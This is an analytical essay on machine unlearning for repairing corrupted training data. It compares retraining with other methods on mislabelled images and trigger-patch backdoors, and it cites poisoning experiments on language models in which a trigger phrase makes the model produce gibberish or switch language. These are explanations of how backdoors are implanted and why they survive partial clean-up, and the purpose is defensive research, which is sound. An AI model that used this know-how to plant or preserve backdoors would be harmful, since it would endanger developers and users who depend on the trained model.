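In *Forget or Fine-tune?*, Santana and Cordeiro (2026) compared retraining with five unlearning methods on wrong labels. Two of the methods were gradient ascent and fine-tuning. Random labelling, which follows the Amnesiac approach, fine-tunes on the retain set together with the forget set, after giving the forget set new, random labels. SalUn restricts most of the forgetting to the weights that matter most to the forget set. MUNBa searches for weight changes that fairly balance forgetting the forget set with preserving performance on the retain set. All five ran for ten epochs on a ResNet-18 that had already been trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR or 100 on Food-101N, a set of 310,009 food photographs with real labelling errors.

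Retraining did best when images were mislabeled as similar classes. On CIFAR-10 with a 40% rate of such errors, the untreated model scored 89.4% and the retrained model 93.3%. Fine-tuning reached 92.8%, and every method except gradient ascent came within about a point of retraining. The order was less clear when the chance of an error depended on the image's content. At a 40% error rate, SalUn averaged 92.2% and retraining 91.8%, but retraining varied by about 2.5 points between runs.

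On Food-101N the results were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untreated | 71.30% |
| Gradient ascent | 71.19% |
| MUNBa | 72.75% |
| Fine-tuning | 72.84% |
| SalUn | 72.86% |
| Random labelling | 73.10% |
| Retrained | 74.19% |

Random labelling achieved 62% of the improvement from retraining, in about a tenth of the time. It fell 1.09 points short of retraining, or about 270 of the 25,000 test images. Santana and Cordeiro write that all the methods substantially beat the untreated model, but gradient ascent scored slightly below it. They ran each method only once on this dataset, so the order of the middle four means little. They also took the forget set from error information supplied with the dataset and did not check whether it was complete, so the retrained model may itself have learned from some wrong labels.

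Random labelling did best here among the unlearning methods, although Amnesiac had produced the features least like a retrained model's in Yong and colleagues' table. The tasks differed, since one group removed a whole class and the other corrected scattered errors, but the two results suggest that a method can recover much of the accuracy of retraining without producing a model that resembles the retrained one internally. A developer who only wants accurate answers could try to match the retrained model's accuracy and ignore its internal features.

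### When the untreated model scored higher

Santana and Cordeiro also directly challenge retraining at full discovery. They corrupted CIFAR-10 with images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes, and gave these foreign images random CIFAR-10 labels, so an apple might be labelled "frog". In some cases they also mislabelled genuine CIFAR-10 images. They then retrained without any of the corrupted samples. The last column below gives the number of clean images that should remain if foreign images replace genuine ones.

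| Genuine images with shuffled labels | Foreign images | Untreated | Retrained | Clean images left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 95.11% | 93.77% | 35,000 |
| None | 60% | 95.11% | 90.98% | 20,000 |
| 30% | 30% | 89.34% | 75.64% | about 20,000 |

The untreated model performed better each time. Santana and Cordeiro conclude that the retrained model is a poor target for this kind of corruption. They argue that the foreign images still help the network learn useful visual features and deleting them leaves it with less data.

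However, the numbers don't fit the experiment as described. In the description of the method, foreign images replace CIFAR-10 images, but in the discussion of the results, the foreign images are inserted and every CIFAR-10 image keeps its correct label.

If the images were inserted, deleting them would restore the original 50,000 clean images exactly. Both retrained models in the first two rows should then match a model trained on clean CIFAR-10, which scored 95.11%, but they scored 93.77% and 90.98%.

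If the foreign images replaced clean ones, the retrained scores make sense, because accuracy falls as the number of clean images falls. The untreated scores are harder to explain. One model was trained on 35,000 clean images and 15,000 foreign ones, and another on 20,000 clean and 30,000 foreign, yet both match the clean model's score to the second decimal place. For this to happen, foreign images with random labels would have to raise accuracy as much as the correctly labelled images they replaced. More likely, all three scores come from a single model trained on clean CIFAR-10.

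This would be more than a misprint in the table. Gradient ascent starts from the untreated model and barely changes it, and it scored 95.03% in the 30% case. So the model Santana and Cordeiro started from probably did score about 95%, whatever data it was trained on. Their code should settle the question, and they plan to release it when the paper is accepted.

The third row has a different problem. Its retrained model scored 15 points lower than the second row's, although by the replacement recipe both had about 20,000 clean images, the same architecture and the same training schedule. That gap is far larger than the variation between runs that the paper reports elsewhere. If the third retrained model had scored about 91%, like the second, it would have beaten the untreated model's 89.34%. The row where retraining appears to lose by the most therefore depends on a score that is hard to reconcile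 with the rest of the table.

I wouldn't put much weight on this experiment until someone repeats it, but the idea is reasonable. A fair test would train one model on a fixed set of 20,000 clean images and another on the same set plus the foreign images. If the model trained with the foreign images were more accurate, the result would count against retraining as a target for accuracy. It would not affect the definition that Yoon and colleagues defend, which requires an unlearned model to match the retrained one even if the retrained one is worse. By Vedernikov's check, it would also show that the foreign images weren't harmful overall and that the developer should have left them in.

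### Relabelling instead of deleting

Deleting a mislabelled image discards a good picture along with its bad label. A developer who knows the right labels can instead train *M*(*R* ∪ *F*′), where *F*′ is the forget set with its labels corrected. This model learns from the same pictures as the original model, and at 100% discovery all its training labels are correct. It may therefore be more accurate than the retrained model *M*(*R*), even when the retrained model and the clean-data model are the same.

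The benefit of relabelling depends on how much data deletion would remove. Losing 500 images out of 50,000 should hardly matter. Santana and Cordeiro's retrained scores roughly indicate how larger losses affect accuracy, if those scores are sound and the foreign images did replace genuine ones. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points when the number of clean images dropped from 50,000 to 35,000, and by 4.1 points when it dropped from 50,000 to 20,000. In their mixed case, half of the deleted images were genuine CIFAR-10 pictures, and correcting their labels would raise the number of clean images from about 20,000 to 35,000. Relabelling should also raise healed accuracy, because the model would train on the correct labels for the mislabelled images.

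Other researchers have corrected published datasets in this way. Santana and Cordeiro mention COCO (everyday photographs) and DDSM (mammograms), and models retrained on the revised versions gave better results. Santana and Cordeiro did not test correct relabelling themselves. Their random labelling differs from this because most of the new labels are also wrong.

Relabelling needs more information than deletion. An automatic filter may flag a label that looks wrong without identifying the right one. In engagement recognition, annotators may never agree on a right label, so it can be simpler to drop the person from the dataset. A foreign image has no correct label among the ten classes, so the developer would have to delete it or add an eleventh class for everything else. Relabelling cannot fix the poisoned images that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested, because the labels are already correct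 and the damage is in the pixels.

Correcting labels suits the trigger patch much better. A patched ship labelled "ship" is evidence that the patch is irrelevant to the label. In the example with 500 poisoned images, correcting the 100 found in the inspection would give the model 100 counterexamples to the 400 missed images. If the developer deletes the 100 instead, every patched image left in the training data has the label "aeroplane".

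## Why retraining fails when some corrupted samples are missed

Goel and colleagues built their case against retraining on forget sets that miss part of the corrupted data. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Developers rarely find all the corrupted data, so the forget set contains only part of it.
2. The retain set therefore still contains the rest.
3. A model trained from scratch on the retain set learns the fault again from those missed samples.
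4. Any method that approximates the retrained model approximates a model with the fault, so it inherits the failure.

Developers miss some corrupted samples, and the missed ones stay in the retain set by definition. A model retrained on that set might not learn the fault again, since a handful of bad samples among 50,000 could have little effect. The outcome depends on how many samples the developer missed and what they have in common, so only an experiment can show whether the fault returns.

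The last step needs no experiment if the method has an (ε, δ) guarantee, because such a method cannot remove a backdoor that every retrained model has. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, the unlearned model must have the backdoor at least 90% of the time, and with an exact method it always does. Goel and colleagues point out that this limit applies to methods that achieve exact unlearning by retraining only the parts of a system that the forget set influenced.

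Most unlearning methods for deep networks don't guarantee a result close to the retrained model, so their results may be very different from it, and the difference could be helpful. But when the retrained model has the backdoor, a method can only remove the backdoor by producing a different model.

### Accuracy as a function of the discovery rate

Goel and colleagues judge a method *U* by two accuracies, each of which depends on the discovery rate *d*. Let *A* be the set of inputs that the corruption affects, such as all pictures with the patch, or all cats and dogs. Let *M*_U be the model that the method produces when a share *d* of the corrupted data is in the forget set. For a randomly drawn image *x* with true label *y*,

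corrected accuracy (*U*, *d*) = Pr[*M*_U(*x*) = *y*, given that *x* is in *A*]

retain accuracy (*U*, *d*) = Pr[*M*_U(*x*) = *y*, given that *x* is not in *A*]

Utility is also called retain accuracy, a slightly misleading name because the experimenters measure it on unseen images, not on the retain set.

With a good method, corrected accuracy rises quickly with *d* and retain accuracy doesn't fall. For retraining, we know both ends of the curve in advance. At *d* = 0, no samples are deleted, so retraining reproduces the faulty original model. At *d* = 100%, it produces the clean-data model. We don't know in advance how retraining performs between these points, in particular whether finding half of the corrupted samples gives the developer anywhere near half of the benefit.

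The formulas assume that someone knows what belongs in *A*. In targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to hide which images are targets, so the developer may not know what to test. In indiscriminate poisoning, *A* includes every possible input, so no inputs remain for measuring retain accuracy. Goel and colleagues accept that such attacks need their own measures.

### Two meanings of "gold standard"

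Goel and colleagues write that retraining "ceases to be a gold standard" when some corrupted samples haven't been found. Their best possible outcome is also a model trained from scratch, but on clean data, and they measure both accuracies against it.

The two statements are compatible because "gold standard" can mean either the result a method should aim for or the reference model a developer can build. In privacy cases, the retrained model *M*(*R*) is both, since the users' requests define the whole forget set. When the developer has missed some corrupted samples, the method should aim for *M*(*D* − *C*), but the developer can still build only *M*(*R*).

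Yoon and colleagues defend comparing against a model trained from scratch without the specified data. Goel and colleagues make the same comparison but leave out all the corrupted data, not just the specified part. If the developer had a full list of the 500 poisoned images, both groups would recommend the same reference model. Their disagreement over the 400 missed images is mostly about what to call unlearning, which a developer doesn't need to settle to fix a backdoor.

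The disagreement is partly substantive, because a developer who gives up the retrained model has no other real model to compare against when checking for suppressed answers. Even in experiments, Goel and colleagues test only whether a repaired model is as accurate as the clean-data model, not whether the two behave alike in other ways. That test seems reasonable for a repair, but it wouldn't detect a backdoor that further training might bring back.

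The clean-data model may also not be the best possible outcome. A model trained on all 500 poisoned images with corrected labels might do slightly better on patched images, so a method that beats the clean-data model isn't necessarily flawed.

### The benchmark

To measure how far retraining falls short of the clean-data model, Goel and colleagues trained a small network (ResNet-9) on CIFAR-10 and a larger one (WideResNet-28x10) on CIFAR-100 and PCam, a set of lymph node tissue scans labeled by whether cancer has spread there. They corrupted 1% of the training data in every experiment except the CIFAR-10 experiment that mixed up cat and dog labels, where they corrupted 10%.

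They then removed 10%, 20%, and so on up to 100% of the corrupted samples, and retrained on the remaining data each time. They also ran fine-tuning, SCRUB, Bad Teacher and selective synaptic dampening with the same forget sets. They repeated each experiment with three random seeds and measured accuracy on unseen images.

When all the corrupted samples had been found, retraining had the highest corrected accuracy of all the methods. When only some had been found, its results depended on the type of corruption. Retraining improved steadily for interclass confusion as the forget set grew. But it brought no improvement for the trigger patch when the developer had found less than 80% of the poisoned images, and even 80% was not enough to remove the backdoor.

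The contents of the retain set help explain the difference. The table shows them for CIFAR-10, where the two confused classes have 5,000 training images each.

| Discovery rate | Poisoned images left | Their share of the retain set | Cat and dog images left with the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (original data) | 500 | 1.00% | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) |
| 20% | 400 | 0.80% | 4,000 of 9,000 (44%) |
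| 50% | 250 | 0.50% | 2,500 of 7,500 (33%) |
| 80% | 100 | 0.20% | 1,000 of 6,000 (17%) |
| 90% | 50 | 0.10% | 500 of 5,500 (9%) |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0 of 5,000 (0%) |

In the original data, half of the cats are labelled "dog" and half of the dogs are labelled "cat", so the labels contain no information about which animal is which. Deleting each mislabelled image raises the share of correct labels, and the retrained model gradually improves. Deleting poisoned images leaves fewer examples of the rule that a patch means "aeroplane", but the training data still contains no exceptions to it.

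The methods that train on the retain set had the same trouble with the trigger patch. SCRUB did somewhat better than fine-tuning on the trigger patch and worse on interclass confusion, but neither method reliably repaired the backdoor. Bad Teacher, which uses random answers, did poorly on both. The exception for the trigger patch was selective synaptic dampening, which does no further training on the retain set.

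Poor tuning probably doesn't explain these failures. Retraining repeats the original training procedure, so there is little to tune. For SCRUB, Goel and colleagues tried eight values of its main setting at every discovery rate and kept the best. Under poisoning, only certain values worked well, and only when the forget set contained most of the poisoned images.

The best value was hard to choose because a setting that gives high overall accuracy can leave the backdoor intact, and the developer may not know the true labels needed to calculate corrected accuracy. Goel and colleagues scored each setting by the unweighted average of the model's accuracy on ordinary validation images and the share of the forget set on which its answer changed. That share includes changes to wrong answers, so it is only a rough measure of repair.

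Retain accuracy does not show that retraining has failed. On average across the ten discovery rates, retraining on the poisoned datasets raised it from 90.5% by 0.75 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and from 73.8% by 0.23 points on CIFAR-100. A developer who tested the new model on ordinary pictures would see a small improvement and might reasonably conclude that retraining had worked.

Tests on unseen images can also miss damage that retraining has left behind. Goel and colleagues repeated the interclass confusion experiments with fewer swapped labels. In the runs with the fewest swaps, the corruption had little visible effect on unseen images of the two classes. But the unlearned models still misclassified training images from those classes, which is a reason to measure healed accuracy too.

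### One hundred missed images

In the 80% row of the table, the developer has found 400 of the 500 poisoned images, but retraining still doesn't remove the backdoor. The 100 missed images are enough to preserve it, though they make up only about 0.2% of the 49,600 images in the retain set. To find 400 by inspecting images at random, people would have had to look at about 40,000 of the original 50,000.

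An experiment in the paper's appendix comes close to checking this. Goel and colleagues trained new models on CIFAR data with only 100 of the 50,000 images (0.2%) poisoned. The original model in this experiment therefore trains on almost exactly the same mixture as the retrained model in the 80% row. If 100 poisoned images can create a backdoor in one model, they should be able to create one in the other.

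The paper is not entirely clear about the result at 0.2%. The text describes it as consistent with the findings at 1% and 2%, but the graph caption lists only the 1% and 2% experiments when it says that retraining and most other methods perform poorly at discovery rates of 80% or less.

Both descriptions could be right if the number of missed images matters more than the discovery rate. The same 80% discovery leaves a different amount of poison in each experiment:

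| Poisoned images at the start | Left after 80% discovery | Discovery rate that leaves 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (0.2%) | 20 | 0% |
| 500 (1%) | 100 | 80% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 200 | 90% |

Although 100 or 200 patched images can sustain a backdoor, 20 may be too few. If so, retraining would follow the same general pattern in all three experiments but recover at a lower discovery rate when the attacker had planted fewer images.

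This is only one possible reading of the two statements, but it is a good reason not to treat 80% as a general threshold. A developer facing a larger attack would probably need to find a larger share of the poisoned images. The CIFAR experiments can't show whether the backdoor depends on the number of poisoned images or on their share of the data, because both datasets have 50,000 training images. The difference would matter a lot for larger datasets, since 0.2% of a billion images is two million.

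### Why SCRUB worked on the medical scans

On PCam, as on CIFAR, retraining, fine-tuning and Bad Teacher failed to remove the backdoor until the forget set contained most of the poisoned scans. The only difference was SCRUB, which did badly against the trigger patch on CIFAR but worked well on PCam even when the forget set contained far fewer of the poisoned scans.

Goel and colleagues had predicted this from the number of labels. SCRUB pushes the model's answers on the forget set away from those of the original model. Suppose the original model gives a patched scan of a tumour a 95% probability of being healthy. PCam has only two labels, so any probability SCRUB takes from "healthy" must go to "tumour", which is correct. On CIFAR-10, the probability SCRUB takes from "aeroplane" can go to any of nine other classes, and only one of them is right.

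When there are only two labels, SCRUB in effect corrects the labels of the poisoned scans in the forget set. Those scans then become counterexamples to the poisoned scans the developer missed, just as relabelled images would. Retraining can't benefit from this because it discards the ones the developer found.

SCRUB's success depends on a special feature of the dataset, so SCRUB isn't a general fix for backdoors. But it removed this backdoor even though it also trains on the contaminated retain set. Retraining's failure therefore extends to other methods that rely on the retain set alone, but not necessarily to methods that also learn from the corrupted samples in the forget set.

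### How far the result extends

Goel and colleagues tested only two simple corruptions. They say they saw no need for more complex ones because the existing methods, including retraining, had already failed on these. That is a fair defence of a negative result, since one simple attack that survives retraining is enough to show that retraining is not a dependable repair. But tests on two corruptions can't show how often retraining fails in practice, or how many missed samples it can tolerate.

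The models are also small by current standards, and all are image classifiers trained on labelled data. Goel and colleagues suggest that the same problem arises in language models, which learn from unlabelled text, but they didn't test any.

The assumption that the developer finds corrupted samples at random probably matters less in these experiments than it would elsewhere, because the patched images all carry the same patch and it makes little difference to retraining which 100 remain. It could matter a lot if an attacker used two triggers, one in 400 images and the other in 100. A random inspection would find some of both, but a filter that detected only the common trigger could find all 400 of those images and none of the other 100. The discovery rate would then be 80% overall but zero for the second backdoor, and retraining would remove the first backdoor completely and leave the second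 unchanged.

Later work has mostly confirmed the result. Schoepf and colleagues extended the tests to random label swaps, to photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) and to vision transformers, a different type of network. They state that, for the same reason, retraining is not a solution when some corrupted samples have not been found. But they add that the harm from missed samples depends strongly on how regular the corruption is.

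A method called RELOAD poses a more serious challenge. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) designed it mainly for privacy, so that a company could delete people's data immediately and have the model unlearn it afterwards (*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*). For corrupted data, they agree that the retrained model is not the gold standard and aim for the clean-data model instead. RELOAD takes one step of gradient ascent, resets the weights that appear most closely tied to the forget set, and then fine-tunes the model on the retain set until its error stops falling.

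In an experiment with 100 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, Newatia and colleagues report high corrected accuracy at every discovery rate from 10% upwards, even though that last stage ought to teach the model the backdoor again. At 10%, the model was fine-tuning on data that still included 90 poisoned images.

Across experiments with 100, 500 and 1,000 poisoned images, RELOAD lowered retain accuracy by about 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, whereas retraining raised it by about one point on both. This suggests that RELOAD may have succeeded because the fine-tuned model had learned less overall and hadn't yet picked up a rule that appeared in only 90 images, though Newatia and colleagues didn't test this. In a variant where they corrected the poisoned images they had found and returned them to the retain set, RELOAD's retain accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by 73 points, to about 1%,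 which is no better than guessing among 100 classes.

It is also unclear whether Newatia and colleagues' figures for corrected accuracy describe unseen images, because they define it as accuracy on the affected data and use the same symbol for the corrupted training samples. They found that Bad Teacher beat RELOAD against poisoning on CIFAR-100, although Goel and colleagues had found Bad Teacher ineffective on the same type of test. Until someone explains that discrepancy, it is hard to know how much of RELOAD's advantage comes from the method rather than the set-up.

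If the result holds up, further training on contaminated data doesn't always bring a backdoor back. The retrained model still wouldn't be a suitable standard, because RELOAD would have succeeded by producing a very different model.

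## How the pattern in the corruption changes what retraining can do

In Goel and colleagues' experiments, retraining repaired more of the interclass confusion as the forget set grew, but barely reduced the trigger patch's effect until the forget set held most of the poisoned images. The discovery rates were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the corruption itself. Schoepf and colleagues therefore describe repair tasks by both the discovery rate and the regularity of the corruption.

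Random label swaps have low regularity, interclass confusion has medium regularity, and the trigger patch has high regularity. Any of the three can occur at any discovery rate, so a developer's problem can be placed on a two-dimensional map of regularity and discovery rate. Familiar tasks from privacy research lie along the edge where all the data to be removed has been identified. Deleting a random subset of the training data has low regularity, and deleting an entire class has high regularity. Schoepf and colleagues report that earlier methods, including retraining, each work in only part of the map, so they designed their own method, REM.

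### Memorised errors and learned rules

A network can give a wrong answer because it memorised one image with its label, or because it learned a rule from many images. Vitaly Feldman, a computer scientist, proposed a way to tell these apart. His memorisation score is the drop in accuracy on a training sample when the model trains without that sample. For an image *x* whose label in the training data is *y*,

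memorisation of *x* = Pr[*M*(*D*)(*x*) = *y*] − Pr[*M*(*D* − *x*)(*x*) = *y*]

The label *y* counts here even if it is wrong. The figures below are invented, but they show how the score behaves.

| Training image | Chance of answer *y*, trained with the image | Trained without it | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture of a frog, labelled "frog" | 99% | 98% | 0.01 |
| Clear picture of a frog, labelled "lorry" | 95% | 1% | 0.94 |
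| Patched ship, labelled "aeroplane", one of 500 patched images | 99% | 99% | 0 |

The memorisation score also measures what a developer gains by retraining without one bad sample. Deleting the mislabelled frog removes the answer "lorry", but deleting one patched ship changes nothing because the model learns the same answer from the other 499 patched images.

Feldman's score uses a training set of one size. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, ask how much other data a model needs before it can predict a sample's label. For a training set of *n* samples, they define

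*C*ₙ(*x*, *y*) = average of Pr[*M*(*S*)(*x*) = *y*] over random training sets *S* of size *n* that leave out *x*

The *consistency score* is the average of *C*ₙ over different values of *n*. It is high if a few other samples are enough to predict the label, and low if even a large training set doesn't help.

Jiang and colleagues explain the idea with English past tenses. Someone who knows a few dozen verbs but has never seen *kick* will probably guess *kicked*, so *kick* has a high score. *Sing* has a middling score, because a learner who knows *ring* and *rang* might guess *sang*. Nobody could work out *went* from other verbs, so *go* has a low score. Learning more verbs can make the guess worse, as when children learn the regular pattern and start saying *goed*.

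The same thing happens with images. Estimating the score precisely for CIFAR-10 would take over two trillion training runs, so Jiang and colleagues approximated it by training 2,000 models at each of nine training-set sizes, from 10% to 90% of the data. For some of the lowest-ranked images, even models trained on 90% of the data predicted the recorded label less often than chance. Jiang and colleagues marked some of these images as possibly mislabelled, and others as ambiguous or unusual, such as a bottle that had fallen over. A frog labelled "lorry" would also rank low, because each additional frog in the training set makes models less likely to answer "lorry".

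A patched ship labelled "aeroplane" would get a high score if the training set contained enough other patched images, meaning that by this measure it is an ordinary, predictable sample. Schoepf and colleagues similarly write that a trigger is, informally speaking, no different from other concepts a network learns, such as a stop sign.

### Measuring the regularity of a corruption

Schoepf and colleagues recommend the consistency score as a formal measure of regularity, calculated on the corrupted data alone. Models train on some of the corrupted samples and then try to predict the wrong labels of the others. For random swaps, they could hardly do better than one in nine, because a frog's wrong label is equally likely to be any of the nine other classes. For interclass confusion, they would be about as accurate as a network is at telling the two classes apart, since every cat in the corrupted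 data is labeled "dog". For the trigger patch, they would be right every time.

This gives the expected order, but the trigger patch gets its perfect score for a trivial reason. All the patched images have the same label, so a model trained only on them never learns another answer. 500 random pictures labelled "aeroplane", with no patch, would score just as well. In the full training set, those 500 errors would behave quite differently from a backdoor, because thousands of correctly labelled ships and frogs contradict them.

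A version more useful for repair would train on all the clean data plus a given number of corrupted samples, then count how often the model gives the corrupted answer to affected inputs it hasn't seen. This would measure how far the corruption spreads from the samples a developer missed. It would also capture the effect of correcting labels, which weakens the rule without making the missed images less similar to each other.

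Schoepf and colleagues treat the three test corruptions as low, medium and high in regularity, but they don't measure it. The corruptions also differ in how much clean data contradicts them, so the results can't show which property matters more.

### Gradual and sudden failure

Healed accuracy after retraining combines two groups of corrupted images, those the developer found and deleted and those the developer missed. At discovery rate *d*,

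healed accuracy = *d* · (accuracy on the deleted images) + (1 − *d*) · (accuracy on the missed images)

The retrained model has never seen the deleted images, so it treats them like any new image. But it has trained on the missed images with their wrong labels.

With random label swaps, the missed errors have almost no effect on the deleted images. The model may still classify one mislabelled frog as a lorry, but it learned what frogs look like from thousands of correct labels. Each error the developer finds is therefore repaired, so healed accuracy rises in proportion to the discovery rate.

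With the trigger patch, the retrained model learns the rule from the poisoned images that were missed and applies it to every patched picture, including the deleted ones. Finding more poisoned images makes no difference until too few remain to teach the rule.

The table gives calculated results for 1,000 corrupted images under simple assumptions: the retrained model classifies 90% of unseen pictures correctly, it memorises every missed label swap, 100 patched images are enough for a perfect backdoor, and none of the patched pictures shows an aeroplane.

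| Discovery rate | Images missed | Healed accuracy, random swaps | Healed accuracy, trigger patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 800 | 18% | 0% |
| 50% | 500 | 45% | 0% |
| 80% | 200 | 72% | 0% |
| 90% | 100 | 81% | 0% |
| 100% | 0 | 90% | 90% |

Real results will be less tidy, but Schoepf and colleagues report the same pattern. They write that when only some of the corrupted data has been found, retraining suffers "more pronounced and sudden drops the higher the regularity".

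Interclass confusion can resemble either column, depending on what fraction of the labels are wrong. In Goel and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, half the labels in the two classes were wrong. If Schoepf and colleagues' 1,000 corrupted images are spread over two classes totaling 10,000 images, only 10% of the labels are wrong even before the developer deletes anything, so most of the damage should be to the swapped images themselves.

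### Retraining's average scores

Schoepf and colleagues tested each corruption at ten discovery rates, from 10% to 100%, with 1,000 corrupted samples and three random seeds. Their main experiments used networks at half their usual capacity, because REM needs the other half for extra neurons. The table shows averages over the three corruptions and ten discovery rates.

| Network and dataset | Healed accuracy, untreated | Healed accuracy, retrained | Utility, untreated | Utility, retrained |
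|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 at half capacity, CIFAR-10 | 35.33% | 53.61% | 89.94% | 90.46% |
| ResNet-9 at full capacity, CIFAR-10 | 15.24% | 44.13% | 90.87% | 91.46% |
| Vision transformer at half capacity, SVHN | 59.44% | 65.33% | 85.92% | 86.26% |

Retraining helped on CIFAR-10, but the retrained models still misclassified around half of the corrupted training images. These averages also overstate how well retraining works when only some of the corruption has been found, because they include complete discovery, where retraining produces the clean-data model. If that model gets about 90% of the corrupted images right, excluding this case lowers retraining's average accuracy on them from 54% to about 50% at half capacity, and from 44% to about 39% at full capacity.

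The average is also a poor guide to any one task. The standard error for the half-capacity retrained models is 2.73 points. If that figure covers all 90 runs, the standard deviation between runs is about 26 points, so many individual results must be far from 54%. The idealised table above shows how this could happen, since under its assumptions the average over the ten discovery rates is 49.5% for random swaps and only 9% for the trigger patch.

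The differences between the networks support the memorisation explanation. Halving the capacity of the ResNet-9 raised the untreated model's healed accuracy from 15% to 35% and lowered utility by less than one point. A smaller network has less room to memorise isolated errors, so it tends to classify a mislabelled frog like any other frog. In further tests, Schoepf and colleagues found that smaller networks fitted random swaps and interclass confusion less closely. They found no such effect with the trigger patch, since a rule that covers every patched image takes up little room.

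The vision transformer also memorised fewer of the less regular errors, according to Schoepf and colleagues. Without treatment, its healed accuracy was already 59%, and retraining added only six points. The gain may have been small because much of the remaining damage came from the trigger patch, and retraining removes that damage only when few poisoned images are left.

### How many missed samples are enough

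Goel and colleagues' CIFAR results left open whether a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned samples or on their share of the training data. Schoepf and colleagues offer a hint from repeating their tests on Imagenette, a small set of ordinary photographs in ten classes, with 100 corrupted images instead of 1,000. When the corruption was highly regular, the methods kept working at lower discovery rates than they had on CIFAR-10. They attribute this to the smaller number of corrupted images, but Imagenette is also much smaller and has different images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that number.

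Experiments on language models provide better evidence. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of four sizes from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed in documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, so that a successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise. A few hundred such documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents made up far less than 0.001% of the largest models' training data.

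Souly and colleagues also continued training an existing model to implant a different backdoor, which made it switch from English to German after a trigger. Although they varied the proportion of poisoned samples about fifty-fold, the attack's success depended mainly on how many the model had seen. They found the same when they poisoned the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

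These experiments measured how backdoors form and did not remove any poisoned documents before retraining. But a retrained model also starts from scratch on a mixture of clean and poisoned data, so it should learn the backdoor if the missed documents are numerous enough. If the model needs at least *k* poisoned samples to learn the rule and the attacker planted *N*, retraining works only when

*d* > 1 − *k* / *N*

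This formula doesn't include the size of the training set, so an attacker who plants ten times as many samples as necessary forces the developer to find more than 90% of them in a dataset of any size. Adding more clean data before retraining wouldn't help much unless some of it contains the trigger with the right answer.

A backdoor does seem to require a minimum number of poisoned samples. The smallest number of documents that Souly and colleagues tried did not produce a working backdoor, which fits the idea that retraining can succeed when only a handful of poisoned samples remain. But the minimum for language models can't be applied to image classifiers, because the two are trained differently. Schoepf and colleagues trained their classifiers for 40 epochs, so each network was trained on every missed image 40 times, whereas large language models are usually trained on most of their text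 only once or a few times.

The arrangement of the poisoned samples matters as well as their number. When Souly and colleagues packed many poisoned samples into the same training batch, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor. They suggest that learning it depends on the number of successive weight updates that include some poison. If so, spreading the missed samples thinly through a large dataset could help the attacker slightly. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the poisoned samples had been arranged. A backdoor might therefore be weaker if the missed samples all came early in training.

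### Random errors with an incomplete forget set

An incomplete forget set should still be useful when the corruption has low regularity. Santana and Cordeiro tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by giving random wrong labels to 20%, 50% or 80% of the training images. They then put between 25% and 100% of the mislabelled images in the forget set and ran three unlearning methods: fine-tuning, SalUn and MUNBa.

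Accuracy on ordinary test images rose steadily with the share of errors found, for all three methods. Even incomplete forget sets brought substantial gains over the untreated model. This happened although the retain sets were still badly contaminated. If a share *η* of the labels is wrong and the developer finds a share *d* of these, the proportion of wrong labels in the retain set is

*η*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *ηd*)

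which gives:

| Share of errors found | 20% of labels wrong | 50% wrong | 80% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 25% | 16% | 43% | 75% |
| 50% | 11% | 33% | 67% |
| 75% | 6% | 20% | 50% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When 20% of the labels are wrong, finding a quarter of the errors leaves about 7,500 mislabelled images in the retain set, but the developer still benefits from retraining. In Goel and colleagues' poisoning experiment, 100 missed images were enough to keep the backdoor. The results aren't directly comparable, because the first experiment measured test accuracy on ordinary images, which wouldn't reveal a backdoor. Still, we would expect this contrast if random errors don't spread.

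Santana and Cordeiro did not retrain any models on the incomplete forget sets, so their test doesn't directly show how well retraining would have done. It would probably have improved steadily too, because it uses the same contaminated retain set as fine-tuning but starts from a model that has learned none of the errors, rather than all of them.

They also claim that relabelling methods still help with incomplete forget sets when errors depend on the content of the image, but the test they report covers only random errors. Content-dependent errors may be harder to deal with because they share a pattern. If annotators tend to call dark pictures of cats "dog", a model could learn that pattern from the mislabelled pictures the developer missed. A steady improvement on random errors is therefore weak evidence that the methods would help with content-dependent ones.

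### The dispute over healed accuracy

Retraining's low scores at low regularity depend on measuring accuracy on the corrupted training images. Most users give a classifier new pictures, and a few random errors among 50,000 training images barely affect its accuracy on those. Retraining raised utility by only about half a point in Schoepf and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, which suggests there was little general damage to repair. A developer could reasonably say that a model that labels new frogs correctly doesn't need fixing just because it still mislabels some of the frogs it trained on.

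Schoepf and colleagues chose the training images because, with random swaps, accuracy on affected test images hardly varied, so it couldn't show which methods had removed the errors. They add that if random errors harm the model more broadly, the harm will appear in utility, which they measure on test images.

This is a good reason to use healed accuracy when studying what unlearning methods do, but it doesn't show that the errors matter to anyone. Test accuracy barely changes, possibly because most of the harm is confined to the training images. Averaging the three corruptions equally gives random swaps a third of the weight in the final score, even if a developer cares almost entirely about the backdoor. The case against retraining still holds at high regularity, because a backdoor affects every new input with the trigger. At low regularity, retraining may work well for a developer who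 has found half of the random errors and wants good answers on new images.

The objection is weaker when errors are common. Santana and Cordeiro's untreated models became less accurate on new images as the proportion of wrong labels rose, so even random errors do general damage when there are enough of them. The objection also assumes that a model won't be run on its training inputs again. A hospital might run a classifier on the stored scans used to train it, and a wrong answer about one patient's scan matters to that patient whatever the classifier's average accuracy.

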